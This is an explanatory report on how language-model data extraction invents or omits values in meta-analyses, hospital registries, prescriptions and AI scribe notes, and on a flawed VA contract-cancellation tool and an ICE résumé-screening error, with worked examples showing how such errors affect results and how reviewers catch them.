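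| System | Runs that returned at least one record |
|---|---|
| Direct | 423 of 540 (78%) |
| Two-step workflow | 396 of 540 (73%) |
| Multi-agent | 350 of 540 (65%) |

The multi-agent system sometimes returned more records than a paper contained. It returned eight records for a paper with three and fifteen for a paper with two. The extraction prompt may have contributed, because it included an instruction to prefer too many records over too few.

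Lu and colleagues distinguish wrong, invented and omitted values, but they report one combined score instead of a rate for each. The score uses three measures:

- *S*, how closely the extracted values match the human ones
- *F*, the share of filled fields that the human record also fills
- *C*, the share of the human record's filled fields that the model also fills

The combined score is 2*SFC*/(*SF* + *C*), and the best average was 0.577. Very different systems could score about the same. With *C* at 0.58, a system with *S* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.60 scores 0.575, and so does one with *S* = 0.60 and *F* = 0.95. In the first system, 40% of the filled fields have no counterpart in the human record. In the second, only 5% lack one, but many of the values are wrong.

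Other studies suggest that omissions and copying errors may be a bigger problem than invention. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, found that models extracting data for meta-analyses were precise but often left out key information. Serdiukov, Dragvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Verified Extraction of the Research Data Using LLM*, found that most of the false DNA sequences in their test were damaged copies of real ones. Their program accepts a sequence only if at least 90% of it can be verified in the article. This catches most inventions, but it could accept a 20-letter sequence with two wrong letters.

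### Does the final result survive?

The original intercropping study examined whether two crops use land more efficiently when their growing periods overlap less. It measured efficiency by dividing each crop's yield in the mixture by its yield when grown alone, then adding the two ratios. A total of 1.2 means separate fields would need 20% more land for the same harvest. A wrong yield therefore changes the total, while a missing one usually removes the experiment from the analysis.

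For the 90 papers, the human data gave a slope of 0.290, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.166 to 0.413. Data from the direct system gave a positive slope with all six models, and five of the slopes were statistically significant, but most were too large. The slope closest to the human one, 0.295, had a confidence interval that included zero. Lu and colleagues conclude that the extracted data are good enough for exploring a question but not for precise estimates.

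Better models can close this gap on some tasks. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had models write programs to prepare survey data. The best model's data reproduced all six regression results exactly. The worst model's programs ran without warnings, but one coding error changed an estimated effect on income from −£38.64 to £10.60.

It is hard to compare the models fairly with people because Lu and colleagues treat the human records as correct. People also make extraction errors, and published estimates of the share of meta-analyses with at least one run as high as 67%. But that figure counts whole analyses, so it is compatible with a far lower error rate per value than the models had. For example, someone who gets one value in 500 wrong has about a 67% chance of making at least one mistake in 550 values. How much an error matters depends mostly on which value is wrong.

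### One wrong standard error

Many meta-analyses weight each study by its precision. The weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, which measures how uncertain the study's result is. The pooled effect is the weighted average of the studies' results.

Suppose three studies estimate effects of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, with standard errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. A model records the last standard error as 0.04, either because it misplaces the decimal point or because the paper doesn't report the standard error and the model invents one.

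| Study | Effect | Correct standard error | Share of weight | Recorded standard error | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 48.5% | 0.1 | 12.1% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 48.5% | 0.1 | 12.1% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.0% | 0.04 | 75.8% |

With the correct data, the weights are 100, 100 and 6.25, and the pooled effect is (20 + 20 + 5) / 206.25, or 0.22. With the error, the last weight becomes 625 and the pooled effect is (20 + 20 + 500) / 825, or 0.65. The least reliable study now dominates the result. The 95% confidence interval also narrows from 0.08–0.35 to 0.59–0.72, which makes the incorrect result look more certain than the correct one.

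A tenfold error in the effect itself would do less damage. If the model recorded Study C's effect as 8.0 but got the standard error right, the pooled effect would be 0.44. Extraction accuracy scores do not reflect such differences. Under Lu and colleagues' rules, 0.04 in place of 0.4 would even earn half a point, because the digits match once the decimal point is removed.

A standard check for disagreement between studies would flag the false record, because Study C now appears very precise and very different from the others. A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies, would reduce the pooled effect to about 0.41, which is still almost twice the correct value.

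If the model had left the standard error blank, the researcher could have looked it up or excluded the study. Excluding it gives a pooled effect of 0.20, only 0.02 below the correct result. Blanks can lead to larger errors if papers with weak results report their standard errors less often, because excluding those papers would make the pooled effect too large.

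## Patient records and prescriptions

A researcher can drop a study with a missing standard error, but a hospital has to treat patients even when their records have gaps. Staff also use the same record for research, finding trial candidates and prescribing, so a false or missing value can be harmless or dangerous depending on the use.

### A lymphoma registry in Essen

University Medicine Essen, a German hospital, uses a language model to collect facts from patient files, some of which contain more than 2,000 documents. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system on a registry of patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Doctors had designed the registry's form before the system existed, so they could not have chosen fields to suit it.

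For each field, the model searches the patient's file and opens documents until it has enough evidence. It then returns a value with links to the supporting passages, or leaves the field blank. One of two nuclear-medicine physicians compared each answer with the hospital's records and accepted or rejected it. Across 74 fields and 99 patients, they made 7,326 judgements.

They accepted 96.4% of the 4,440 returned values and 96.8% of the 2,886 blanks. In the other 92 blanks, the file did contain a value. The results varied greatly between types of field:

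| Type of field | Returned values accepted | Blanks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Category from a list | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Number | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Yes or no | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Free text | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Date | 91.8% | 69.8% |
| Table | 71.2% | 98.9% |

Most of the model's errors with dates were ones it left blank even though they were in the file. This was true of about 61 of the 202 dates it left blank. The model also filled in tables, including a timeline of each patient's treatments. It seldom left a table blank by mistake, but the physicians rejected 59 of the 205 it filled in. Some of the rejected tables lacked rows or had extra ones, and others had missing or guessed dates.

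Dates are hard to extract from a long file because it contains so many. When the model returned a wrong date, it had often picked the date of the wrong clinical event. The hospital's timestamps are little help, since they matched the date in the document's text in at most 58.8% of cases and were more than a day off in 36.5%. One patient's history appeared to last 739,726 days, or about 2,025 years. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues attribute this to corrupt timestamps, and a default date of 1 January in the year 1 would produce roughly that figure.

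### What the average hides

Ten of the 74 fields accounted for 182 of the 253 rejections. The physicians rejected 18% of the answers in those ten fields and about 1% in the other 64. They rejected the date of death or last follow-up most often, for 44 of the 99 patients, and the diagnosis date only seven times.

A researcher studying genetic markers could therefore use most of the registry with little correction. Someone studying survival needs every patient's date of death or last follow-up, but almost half of those dates are wrong or missing. Neither researcher could predict this from the overall acceptance rate of 96.5%.

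The average also depends on the form's mix of field types. Forty-five of the 74 fields were categories, which the model handled well, and only nine were dates or tables. If the form had contained equal numbers of all six types, with the same acceptance rate for each type, the average would have been 92.6%.

The physicians labelled no value as hallucinated and only one as filling a field that should have been blank. This is a good result, but the hallucination label covered only values that no cited passage supported. A date from the wrong event counted as incorrect instead, because it had a real source. The guessed dates in the tables must also have received some other label, although a guessed date is an invention even if the rest of the row is sound. The labels were also rough, since the physicians marked only nine rejections as missed values although 92 of the rejected answers were blanks.

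Only one physician judged each answer, after seeing what the model had proposed, so nobody knows how many errors both the model and the physician missed.

### Empty boxes on maternity forms

In *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026) tested models on handwritten maternity records from South Africa. The records feed a registry of about 15,000 women, which tracks how medicines taken in pregnancy affect births. Clerks currently type in the details.

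In a first test on four forms with simulated data, most of the 17 models left at least 85% of the empty fields blank, but even the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, filled 7% of them. Four forms are too few to rank models reliably. On 49 real forms, nine models filled between 6% (GPT-5.4) and 23% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the empty fields.

The form has nearly 200 fields, and many are usually empty. If 100 were empty on each form, a rate of 6% would mean six invented values per woman and about 90,000 in the whole registry.

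These values would not be spread evenly. On average, seven of the models filled four fields almost every time they were empty:

| Field | Share of empty fields that the models filled |
|---|---|
| Method used to estimate the due date | 100% |
| Family history of diabetes | 98% |
| Family history of tuberculosis | 98% |
| HIV status at the first visit | 96% |

Pather and colleagues suggest that the models mistook the layout of the due-date boxes for a tick, and they find no clear cause for the errors on HIV status. Part of the 6% may instead come from the prompt's instructions, under which the models were to write "0" for an empty box in the due-date and family-history fields. If the reference record had null there, a model that followed this instruction would have counted as inventing a value. The permitted values for HIV status included "Un-known", which could have had the same effect.

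A "0" for family history of diabetes looks like a "no", but an empty box may only mean that nobody asked. If a registry stores both as "0", people who use its data can't tell them apart.

The researchers also ran the test without listing the permitted values. This made no difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which filled 6% and 8% of the empty fields either way. GPT-5 Mini filled 17% when given the lists and 7% when not. It often returned a whole list instead of choosing a value from it.

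### Absent or only hard to read

When a model extracts no value from a handwritten page, the writer may have left it out or the model may have been unable to read it. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases on 200 prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India. Two annotators labelled each field as clear, partly legible, blurred or not visible.

The two middle labels together make up the hard fields. A person had managed to read each of them, so a blank there counted as an omission and not as caution. Fields labelled not visible were absent from the page. Four models read every prescription three times:

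| Model | Absent fields filled | Hard fields left blank | Clear fields left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7% | 22% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 9% | 24% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 19% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 20% | 11% |

The two models that attempted the most hard fields also filled in the most fields that had no value. Somil and colleagues see a trade-off between attempting hard fields and leaving absent ones blank, but the gain was very small relative to the added errors. Compared with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 attempted 198 more fields that had a value and filled in 1,483 more that had none. It was also less accurate overall at reading values.

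The researchers ranked invented values by how much harm they could do. Medicines and active ingredients ranked highest, followed by clinical details such as symptoms, then administrative details such as registration numbers. Muse Spark invented the fewest values in each group. Claude Opus 5 invented the most overall, but GPT-5.6 invented the most in the medicine group, with 600 in 600 readings, although it had filled the fewest absent fields.

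Most errors in the medicine group were wrong active ingredients, which partly explains the apparent contradiction. Indian prescriptions usually give only a brand name, so the model has to supply the ingredient from memory. The benchmark counted a supplied ingredient as an invention only if it was wrong. A developer could avoid many of these errors by having the model copy the brand name and then looking up the ingredient in a drug database, as with the Crossref lookups for articles.

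The models scored 47–58% on the medicine table, compared with 76–79% on the rest of the prescription. Part of that gap comes from stricter marking, since nearly correct answers in the medicine table received no credit. The benchmark gives no separate result for doses.

### One dose in three uses

Suppose a hospital letter says that a patient takes the steroid prednisolone. If the letter doesn't give a dose, a model might invent one, such as 5 mg a day. If the letter does give a dose, the model might miss it and return null.

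A registry's count of patients who take prednisolone is the same whether the model invents a missing dose or leaves it blank, but an invented dose can change the average. Suppose 800 of 1,000 letters give a dose, with an average of 20 mg, and the model returns 5 mg for the other 200. The average falls to 17 mg, and the researcher has no sign that anything is wrong. If the model leaves those 200 blank, the average stays at 20 mg, and the researcher can report how many doses are missing.

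Inventing values is therefore usually worse here than leaving blanks, although blanks can mislead too. If the 200 patients were sicker than the rest and took 40 mg, the true average would be 24 mg. The 20 mg average calculated with blanks would be too low, but still closer than the 17 mg calculated with invented values.

Suppose a model extracts doses from patient records to find candidates for a trial that accepts only patients who take 10 mg or less. If the model invents a dose of 5 mg, an unsuitable patient may be added to the list of candidates. Staff normally check the list before they enrol anyone, so the error mainly wastes their time. Overlooking a stated dose of 5 mg does more harm if the program rejects records without a dose, because it then excludes a suitable patient and nobody is likely to check the rejected records. An invented dose of 40 mg would exclude the patient in the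 same way.

Missed candidates are a problem in such searches. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* tested the older ChatGPT-4.0 on 124 cases from a breast cancer clinic, 19 of which were suitable for at least one trial. The model was good at recognising unsuitable patients, but the share of suitable patients it found ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the trial. Doctors' results also varied, although at least one of them recognised 18 of the 19.

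A program that screens patients for a trial can ask for missing information instead of rejecting the patient. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a program that sorts patients into eligible, not eligible and ambiguous. When information is missing, it emails the trial's investigator and uses the reply to sort the patient again. The researchers tested it on made-up cases, so busy investigators might answer less reliably in practice.

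In a treatment order, an invented dose is more dangerous than a missing one. A pharmacist who sees "prednisolone 5 mg" has no reason to suspect that the letter gave no dose, and a patient who needs 40 mg would receive an eighth of that. A blank dose holds up the order until someone asks, which could matter in an emergency, but the pharmacist can see that the dose is missing.

This protection is lost if the model omits the whole drug, because the order then has no empty dose field for anyone to notice. The patient may stop receiving prednisolone in hospital, and suddenly stopping a long-term steroid can cause serious illness.

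### When a blank looks like "none"

A missed allergy is dangerous because a doctor may take an empty allergy field to mean that the patient has no allergies. If a letter mentions a penicillin allergy and the model leaves it out, the doctor may prescribe penicillin. An invented penicillin allergy usually does less harm, since the patient gets a different antibiotic, though that drug may work less well.

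The software can prevent some of this confusion by storing a named allergy, "no known allergies" and "not recorded" as three different values. Staff at the South African clinics often write "Nil known" in the allergy field, so the next reader knows that someone considered the question. A null value preserves the difference only if the doctor's screen displays it as "not recorded" rather than as a blank.

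Omissions are common in notes by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54–86% of all errors. Its companion study, *One note in three* (2026), examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 consultations. It found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes, and the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines.

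Two of the three scribes also invented physical examinations, recording them for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. A doctor who later reads such an entry could decide not to examine the patient.

An omission can create a false statement. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the protective covering of the nerves. The AI scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told of a condition that the test had ruled out.

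### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the invitation to a summary by Annie, an AI tool that the man's doctor's practice used to process incoming documents.

The man had recently gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary omitted this and instead recorded chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the source as "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

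A staff member had noticed the errors and begun to correct them. According to an NHS representative, that person was then distracted and saved the original version by mistake. The false record went into the file even though the practice required a human to review every document.

The man discovered the cause the next day, when a nurse at a routine blood test asked about his diabetes. Nolan reviewed the records and reports no physical injury. The invented drug list could have been more dangerous in an emergency, when the man might have been unable to correct it.

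A false diagnosis can also spread from one AI summary to the next. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested this by adding AI-generated diagnoses to old hospital records and having models summarise them. A clinician checked 24 pairs of summaries and found that ten had carried over an added diagnosis, each time described as a possibility. The researchers chose the pairs to cover different cases, so ten in 24 is not an estimate of how often this happens. The clinician also thought the records supported some of the added diagnoses.

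### How often reviewers catch errors

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to check what a model has written. How well this works is hard to measure, because someone first has to find the errors the clinician missed.

One comparison suggests that clinicians miss many errors in AI-written notes. *One note in three* cites a 2026 study by a scribe vendor in which clinicians working alone found errors in 6.2% of notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians overlooked about three-quarters of the faulty notes if every error the reviewer found was real, and possibly a smaller share if some were false alarms.

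Part of the reason is that clinicians do not check everything. Those surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors before checked more. Some may have skipped only passages they considered safe, and the survey cannot show whether errors reached the record as a result.

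A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) cites a pilot in which clinicians signed nearly 15% of AI-written notes without changes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correct note needs no changes and 94.7% of the notes in the pilot had no serious errors.

Human review can work well in some conditions. *For the record*, a review article on voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a language model's mistakes may be harder to notice because they tend to read smoothly, while speech-recognition software often produces a wrong word that can make the sentence look odd.

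Randomised trials give better evidence of what happens when people and models work together. Parikh, Kolla, Beothy and their colleagues had research staff review cancer patients' records for trial eligibility, with or without a model's help. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the combination was more accurate than either people or the model alone. The gain was modest, and the staff saved almost no time, taking 37.4 minutes per record with the model and 37.8 without it. In some areas, automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily, limited their performance. The physicians in Essen said they worked about three times faster with their system, but this was their own estimate.

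Training does not remove automation bias. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment with 27 radiologists, in which the effect was even larger. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%.

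Both experiments concerned diagnosis, where the doctor must weigh uncertain evidence. Checking an extracted dose should be easier, provided the reviewer opens the letter and looks for it.

### Checking for what is missing

A reviewer can check a returned value by reading the passage the model cites. If the model leaves a field blank, it cites no passage, so the reviewer may have to search the whole file.

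Automated checkers also have more difficulty detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues gave models pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the models rated the faulty note lower. Guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of the checker scored 0.79–0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but 0.50–0.63 when a fact was missing.

Changing the wording of the prompt did not help much. A different procedure did:

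1. The model lists the facts that the conversation established.
2. It looks for each fact in the note.
3. It reports any fact that it cannot find.

Two versions of this method detected only 25% and 37% of the notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the complete ones.

People may be less prone to overlooking omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. But *For the record* concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly difficult for people to spot. The difference may depend on how well the reviewer knows the consultation. A doctor who has just seen the patient can remember an allergy missing from the record, while a clerk has only the documents.

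*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader also helps less if both readers struggle with the same cases. Suppose a model gets 4% of fields wrong. A reviewer who catches three-quarters of those errors reduces the rate to 1%. If most of the errors are in entries that confuse people too, the reviewer may catch only a quarter of them, which reduces the rate to only 3%.

In some records, people and models make different mistakes. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) found this in ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. It recommends using software to catch mechanical errors and sending a person the fields that depend on interpretation. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, a model found an outcome that the human reviewers had missed.

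In the Essen results, someone who rechecked every blank would have to search for 2,886 values to find the 92 omissions. Rechecking only the 202 blank dates would find about 61 of them, or two-thirds of the omissions with 7% of the searches.

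## Contract cancellations and recruit training in the US government

In 2025 two US agencies used AI tools to sort contracts and recruits into categories. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care and benefits to veterans, used one to find contracts it could cancel. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, used another to find recruits with police experience. Both tools made mistakes. Anyone who read the original contracts and résumés could have spotted many of them, so the harm depended on whether officials read those documents before acting.

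### A tool for choosing contracts

In February 2025 President Donald Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Veterans Affairs had about 76,000 contracts. On 17 March Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, started work there for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. He finished the first version of his tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. He had almost 15 years of software experience but no formal training in AI and no background in health care or government.

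ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of the tool in June 2025. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, a source had given the reporters the code and some of its results. Lavingia also published a version of the code himself. It processed each contract in two passes:

1. **Extraction.** An OpenAI model read the first 10,000 characters of the contract and returned its number, its total value and other details.
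2. **Classification.** The model saw the first 10,000 characters again and decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel.

ProPublica estimates that 10,000 characters is about 2,500 words, which covers only the first few pages of a contract. Its experts pointed out that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model that the department already had a contract for. Even an older model could have processed a long contract in several parts, though that would have taken more time and money.

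The same general instructions came before both passes, so the model received guidance about "soft services" and diversity programmes even when it only had to find a contract's number and value. The experts said that irrelevant instructions like these can confuse a model.

### A thousand contracts at $34 million

The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000.

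ProPublica describes these values as hallucinated, but the causes it gives are different kinds of error. Sometimes the model received an outdated version of a contract, so it could copy the value correctly and still be wrong about the current contract. In other cases it took an irrelevant number from the page, or chose the wrong amount when a contract gave several, such as a price for the first year, a higher price including every optional extension, and a maximum for all future orders.

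The missing text created a third risk. If a contract stated its total value only after the first 10,000 characters, the correct answer from the text supplied was a blank, and any amount the model returned would be invented. ProPublica does not say how many of the errors arose this way.

| Cause | Does the returned number appear in the text? | Would a check against current records catch it? |
|---|---|---|
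| Outdated version | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong amount chosen | Yes | Yes |
| Value beyond the first 10,000 characters | Perhaps not | Yes |

USASpending, a public government website, lists federal contracts and their current values, so a program could have looked up the values instead of extracting them with a model, as other programs look up publication details in Crossref. The lookup would have needed the right contract number, which the tool also extracted with a model, but a wrong number would often have led to a different supplier and exposed the mistake.

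None of the three causes readily explains why so many contracts received the same value, $34 million. Outdated versions and stray numbers would normally produce different amounts for different contracts. Many of the files may have shared a passage containing that figure, or something in the program may have supplied it. The repetition made the problem easy to find, because anyone who sorted the contracts by value would have seen the same amount about 1,100 times. Counting articles by day would similarly reveal a suspicious number dated 1 January.

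The false values may have had little influence on which contracts the tool flagged. Nearly all of the model's justifications concerned direct patient care, although the prompt also asked it to consider whether some prices were reasonable. ProPublica names no contract that the department cancelled because of an inflated value. The false values would have mattered more to someone who used them to estimate savings or to decide which contracts to review first.

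### How the tool labelled contracts

The prompt told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. GIJN describes a scale that put bedside nurses at level 0, which was safe from cancellation, and consultants the department couldn't replace with its own staff at level 1. Work "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care was "munchable", meaning it could be cancelled, as were diversity programmes. But the prompt didn't define a "necessary consultant" or "core medical/benefits", or tell the model what a hospital needs to function.

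The model flagged several contracts for internet service at the department's offices, on the grounds that internet access was far removed from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it themselves. It also flagged a contract for checking medical records and billing, even though its justification described the work as essential. Better extraction would not have prevented either mistake, because the model had correctly identified what the contracts were for.

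More than 500 contracts received the label because the model classified the work as something employees could do. The prompt listed tasks that the department could "easily" take over. Lavingia later acknowledged that contractors might do some of these tasks better, and that a hiring freeze prevented the department from recruiting people to replace the contractors.

The prompt also contained corrections for earlier mistakes. ProPublica found that all of them addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought that someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Corrections that only address missed contracts tend to increase both correct and incorrect flags. Measuring the effect would have required labeling a sample of contracts by hand, as Kostikova and colleagues did with papers before sorting them by topic.

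The cut-off also caused the model to miss some contracts. It was instructed to cancel diversity programmes, but it flagged very few contracts for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the opening pages of a contract were unlikely to mention such programmes.

### The ceiling-lift contract

One contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves. It covered medical centres including three sites in Maryland, and described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients".

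In the first pass, the model returned "not found" for every field. In the second, it labelled the contract munchable. Its justification was that there was no evidence of essential medical work, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

The first pass invented no supplier, value or description, which is roughly what a developer would want when evidence is missing. But the second pass treated the lack of evidence as a reason to cancel. The label would have been the same if the model had invented a description such as "administrative support", so leaving the fields blank did not protect the contract.

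ProPublica does not explain why the model found nothing. The relevant details may have come after the cut-off, or the program may have failed to read the file's text. In either case, "not found" meant only that the details were absent from what the model received. The blanks were omissions when compared with the full contract. The second pass had no way to distinguish a contract that lacked the details from one that had been read badly.

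A short check for a contract number between the two passes would have helped. Almost every government contract has one, so a missing number is a strong sign that something went wrong with the file. The program could have stopped and sent the document to a person. It could also have allowed a third label, "not enough information", and withheld the munchable label unless the model quoted a passage describing the work.

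Showing reviewers which fields were blank would also have helped. A reviewer who sees "munchable" beside a row of fields marked "not found" has good reason to open the contract. The label alone doesn't show that anything was missing, just as a dashboard's count of frustrated customers doesn't show that nobody transcribed their calls.

### Staff review

Lavingia did not present the labels as final decisions. He told ProPublica that he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". He gave department employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top. He said that staff corrected the wrong values and that no contract was cancelled without human review. He also blamed the short deadline and the tools available to him.

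The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the project, calling the review of contracts a "commonsense precedent". In a statement ProPublica reported after a congressional forum, he said the decisions were based on several levels of review, including by career experts responsible for the contracts. He had also said the department would not cancel services to veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan.

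This defence is reasonable in principle, but it depends on whether reviewers have time to read the contracts and the power to reject the labels. If experts use a list only to decide where to look first, it can contain many errors and do little harm, just as a misfiled paper does little harm in a literature survey. The difference between preparing a decision and largely determining it also matters in European law.

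Accounts of the department's earlier reviews give reasons for doubt. One employee told ProPublica that they had only a few hours to justify a contract, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters, or about 40 words. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, later found that on 21 February officials had received 1,049 contract actions to review within 11 hours, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a sardonic post on a blog about government. If fifty people had shared that work, they would have had about half an hour for each action, including approval. Some offices missed the deadline, and a director told the inspector general that senior advisers and DOGE representatives had ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

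A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, found that the department's leaders also cancelled many contracts that staff had described as vital. On 25 February Doug Collins, the department's secretary, announced nearly $2 billion in cancellations. Within two hours, the acting head of the department's health service had identified more than 100 cancellations that could harm clinical trials, cancer care or suicide prevention, and he asked officials to reconsider.

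Some of these objections and the publicity that followed had an effect. *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) reports that the department had planned to cut 875 contracts but pulled back on some after news coverage of the services involved. In March it announced that it was ending 585.

All of this happened before Lavingia wrote his tool, so it does not show how carefully anyone reviewed his list. But similar pressure continued afterwards. The inspector general counted at least 47 orders between February and June to justify, pause, end or reinstate contracts. Many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions.

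### How many contracts the department cancelled

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025 ProPublica had confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One paid for maintenance of a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. Another paid for the analysis of blood samples, and a third for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The department may have cancelled more of the flagged contracts, but it did not release a complete and accurate list.

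The overlap does not prove that the tool caused those cancellations, because officials looking for the same kinds of contract could have chosen them independently. The tool could not have selected the 585 cancellations announced in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), since that press release appeared on 5 March, 13 days before the tool existed.

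Counts of all the department's cancellations vary with who counted and what they included:

| Who counted | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| The department, March 2025 | 585 | Contracts it had begun to cancel |
| Democrats on the Senate committee, June 2025 | 655 | Contracts they identified as cancelled |
| The department, July 2025 | 1,667 | Contracts it listed as ended or being ended |
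| The inspector general, checking the July list | 366 | Items the department had in fact terminated |
| The inspector general, across all the lists reviewed | 435 | Terminated actions, out of 2,210 |

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, had asked the inspector general to investigate in a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025). According to ProPublica, they wrote that the use of AI added "an entire new level of unease" about how the department made and checked its decisions.

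In September 2026, the inspector general reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had terminated 435 contract actions worth about $1.1 billion. The department had initially reported $120.9 billion, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, explains that one contract can include several actions, such as separate orders for supplies, so the 435 is not directly comparable with the earlier counts of contracts.

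Much of the July list was wrong because it included about 1,300 orders that had ended as planned, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. These errors had nothing to do with reading contracts. One official told the inspector general that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended".

Another false value had reached Congress in May 2025, when the department listed a contract action worth just over $74 million at more than $21 billion. Bureaucracy Times reports that the inspector general blamed a tracking dashboard that miscalculated values and officials who did not know government contracting terms. A faulty calculation can therefore produce errors as large as a language model's, so someone still has to check implausible figures against the original records.

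The inspector general's findings were not all critical. Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, notes that the reviews were hurried but generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts. Those requirements govern how an agency ends a contract, so compliance does not show that the agency chose the right contracts to end. The totals also do not show how many of the 435 terminations, if any, began with a label from Lavingia's tool.

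The department reinstated 17 of the 366 actions from the July list. Settlements with suppliers cost it nothing in 150 cases and about $10.6 million in another 117. Those sums do not reflect the effects of losing a service. At the forum in Congress, Benjamin Ambrose described his former work fixing faults between computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. He said nobody at the department was left to do it. ProPublica does not say whether the tool had flagged the contract for that work.

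### Recruits with "officer" in their résumés

In January 2026, NBC News reported an AI error that affected ICE recruits, citing two unnamed officials, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*. ICE was recruiting quickly and offered two training routes. Recruits with law enforcement experience took four weeks of training online, while everyone else was supposed to attend an eight-week course in person at an academy in Georgia.

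A tool that scanned résumés sent anyone whose résumé included the word "officer" to the shorter course. Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* gives the example of compliance officers, who usually check whether a company follows rules. The tool also selected applicants who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers. It classed most of the new applicants as experienced, although many had never worked for a police force or federal law enforcement agency.

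The reports name neither the model nor its supplier. The tool may have used a language model, or it may have been a simple keyword search, which would make this kind of mistake. The error was also a misclassification rather than an invented field, since the word "officer" was in the résumés and the tool misclassified applicants based on it.

Gizmodo mentions another ICE case that was closer to invention. At least one agent gave ChatGPT limited information about an incident and had it make up the rest of an official use-of-force report. ChatGPT lacked the details it needed for that report, whereas the résumé in the recruitment case could have supplied enough information to correct the label.

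Suppose 200 of 1,000 recruits had police experience, and the tool recognised all of them but also selected half of the other 800. It would send 600 people to the shorter course, 400 of them by mistake. This made-up example shows two ways to detect the error. Someone who expected about 200 experienced recruits should be suspicious of 600. A reviewer could also find all 400 mistakes by reading only the 600 selected résumés, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each.

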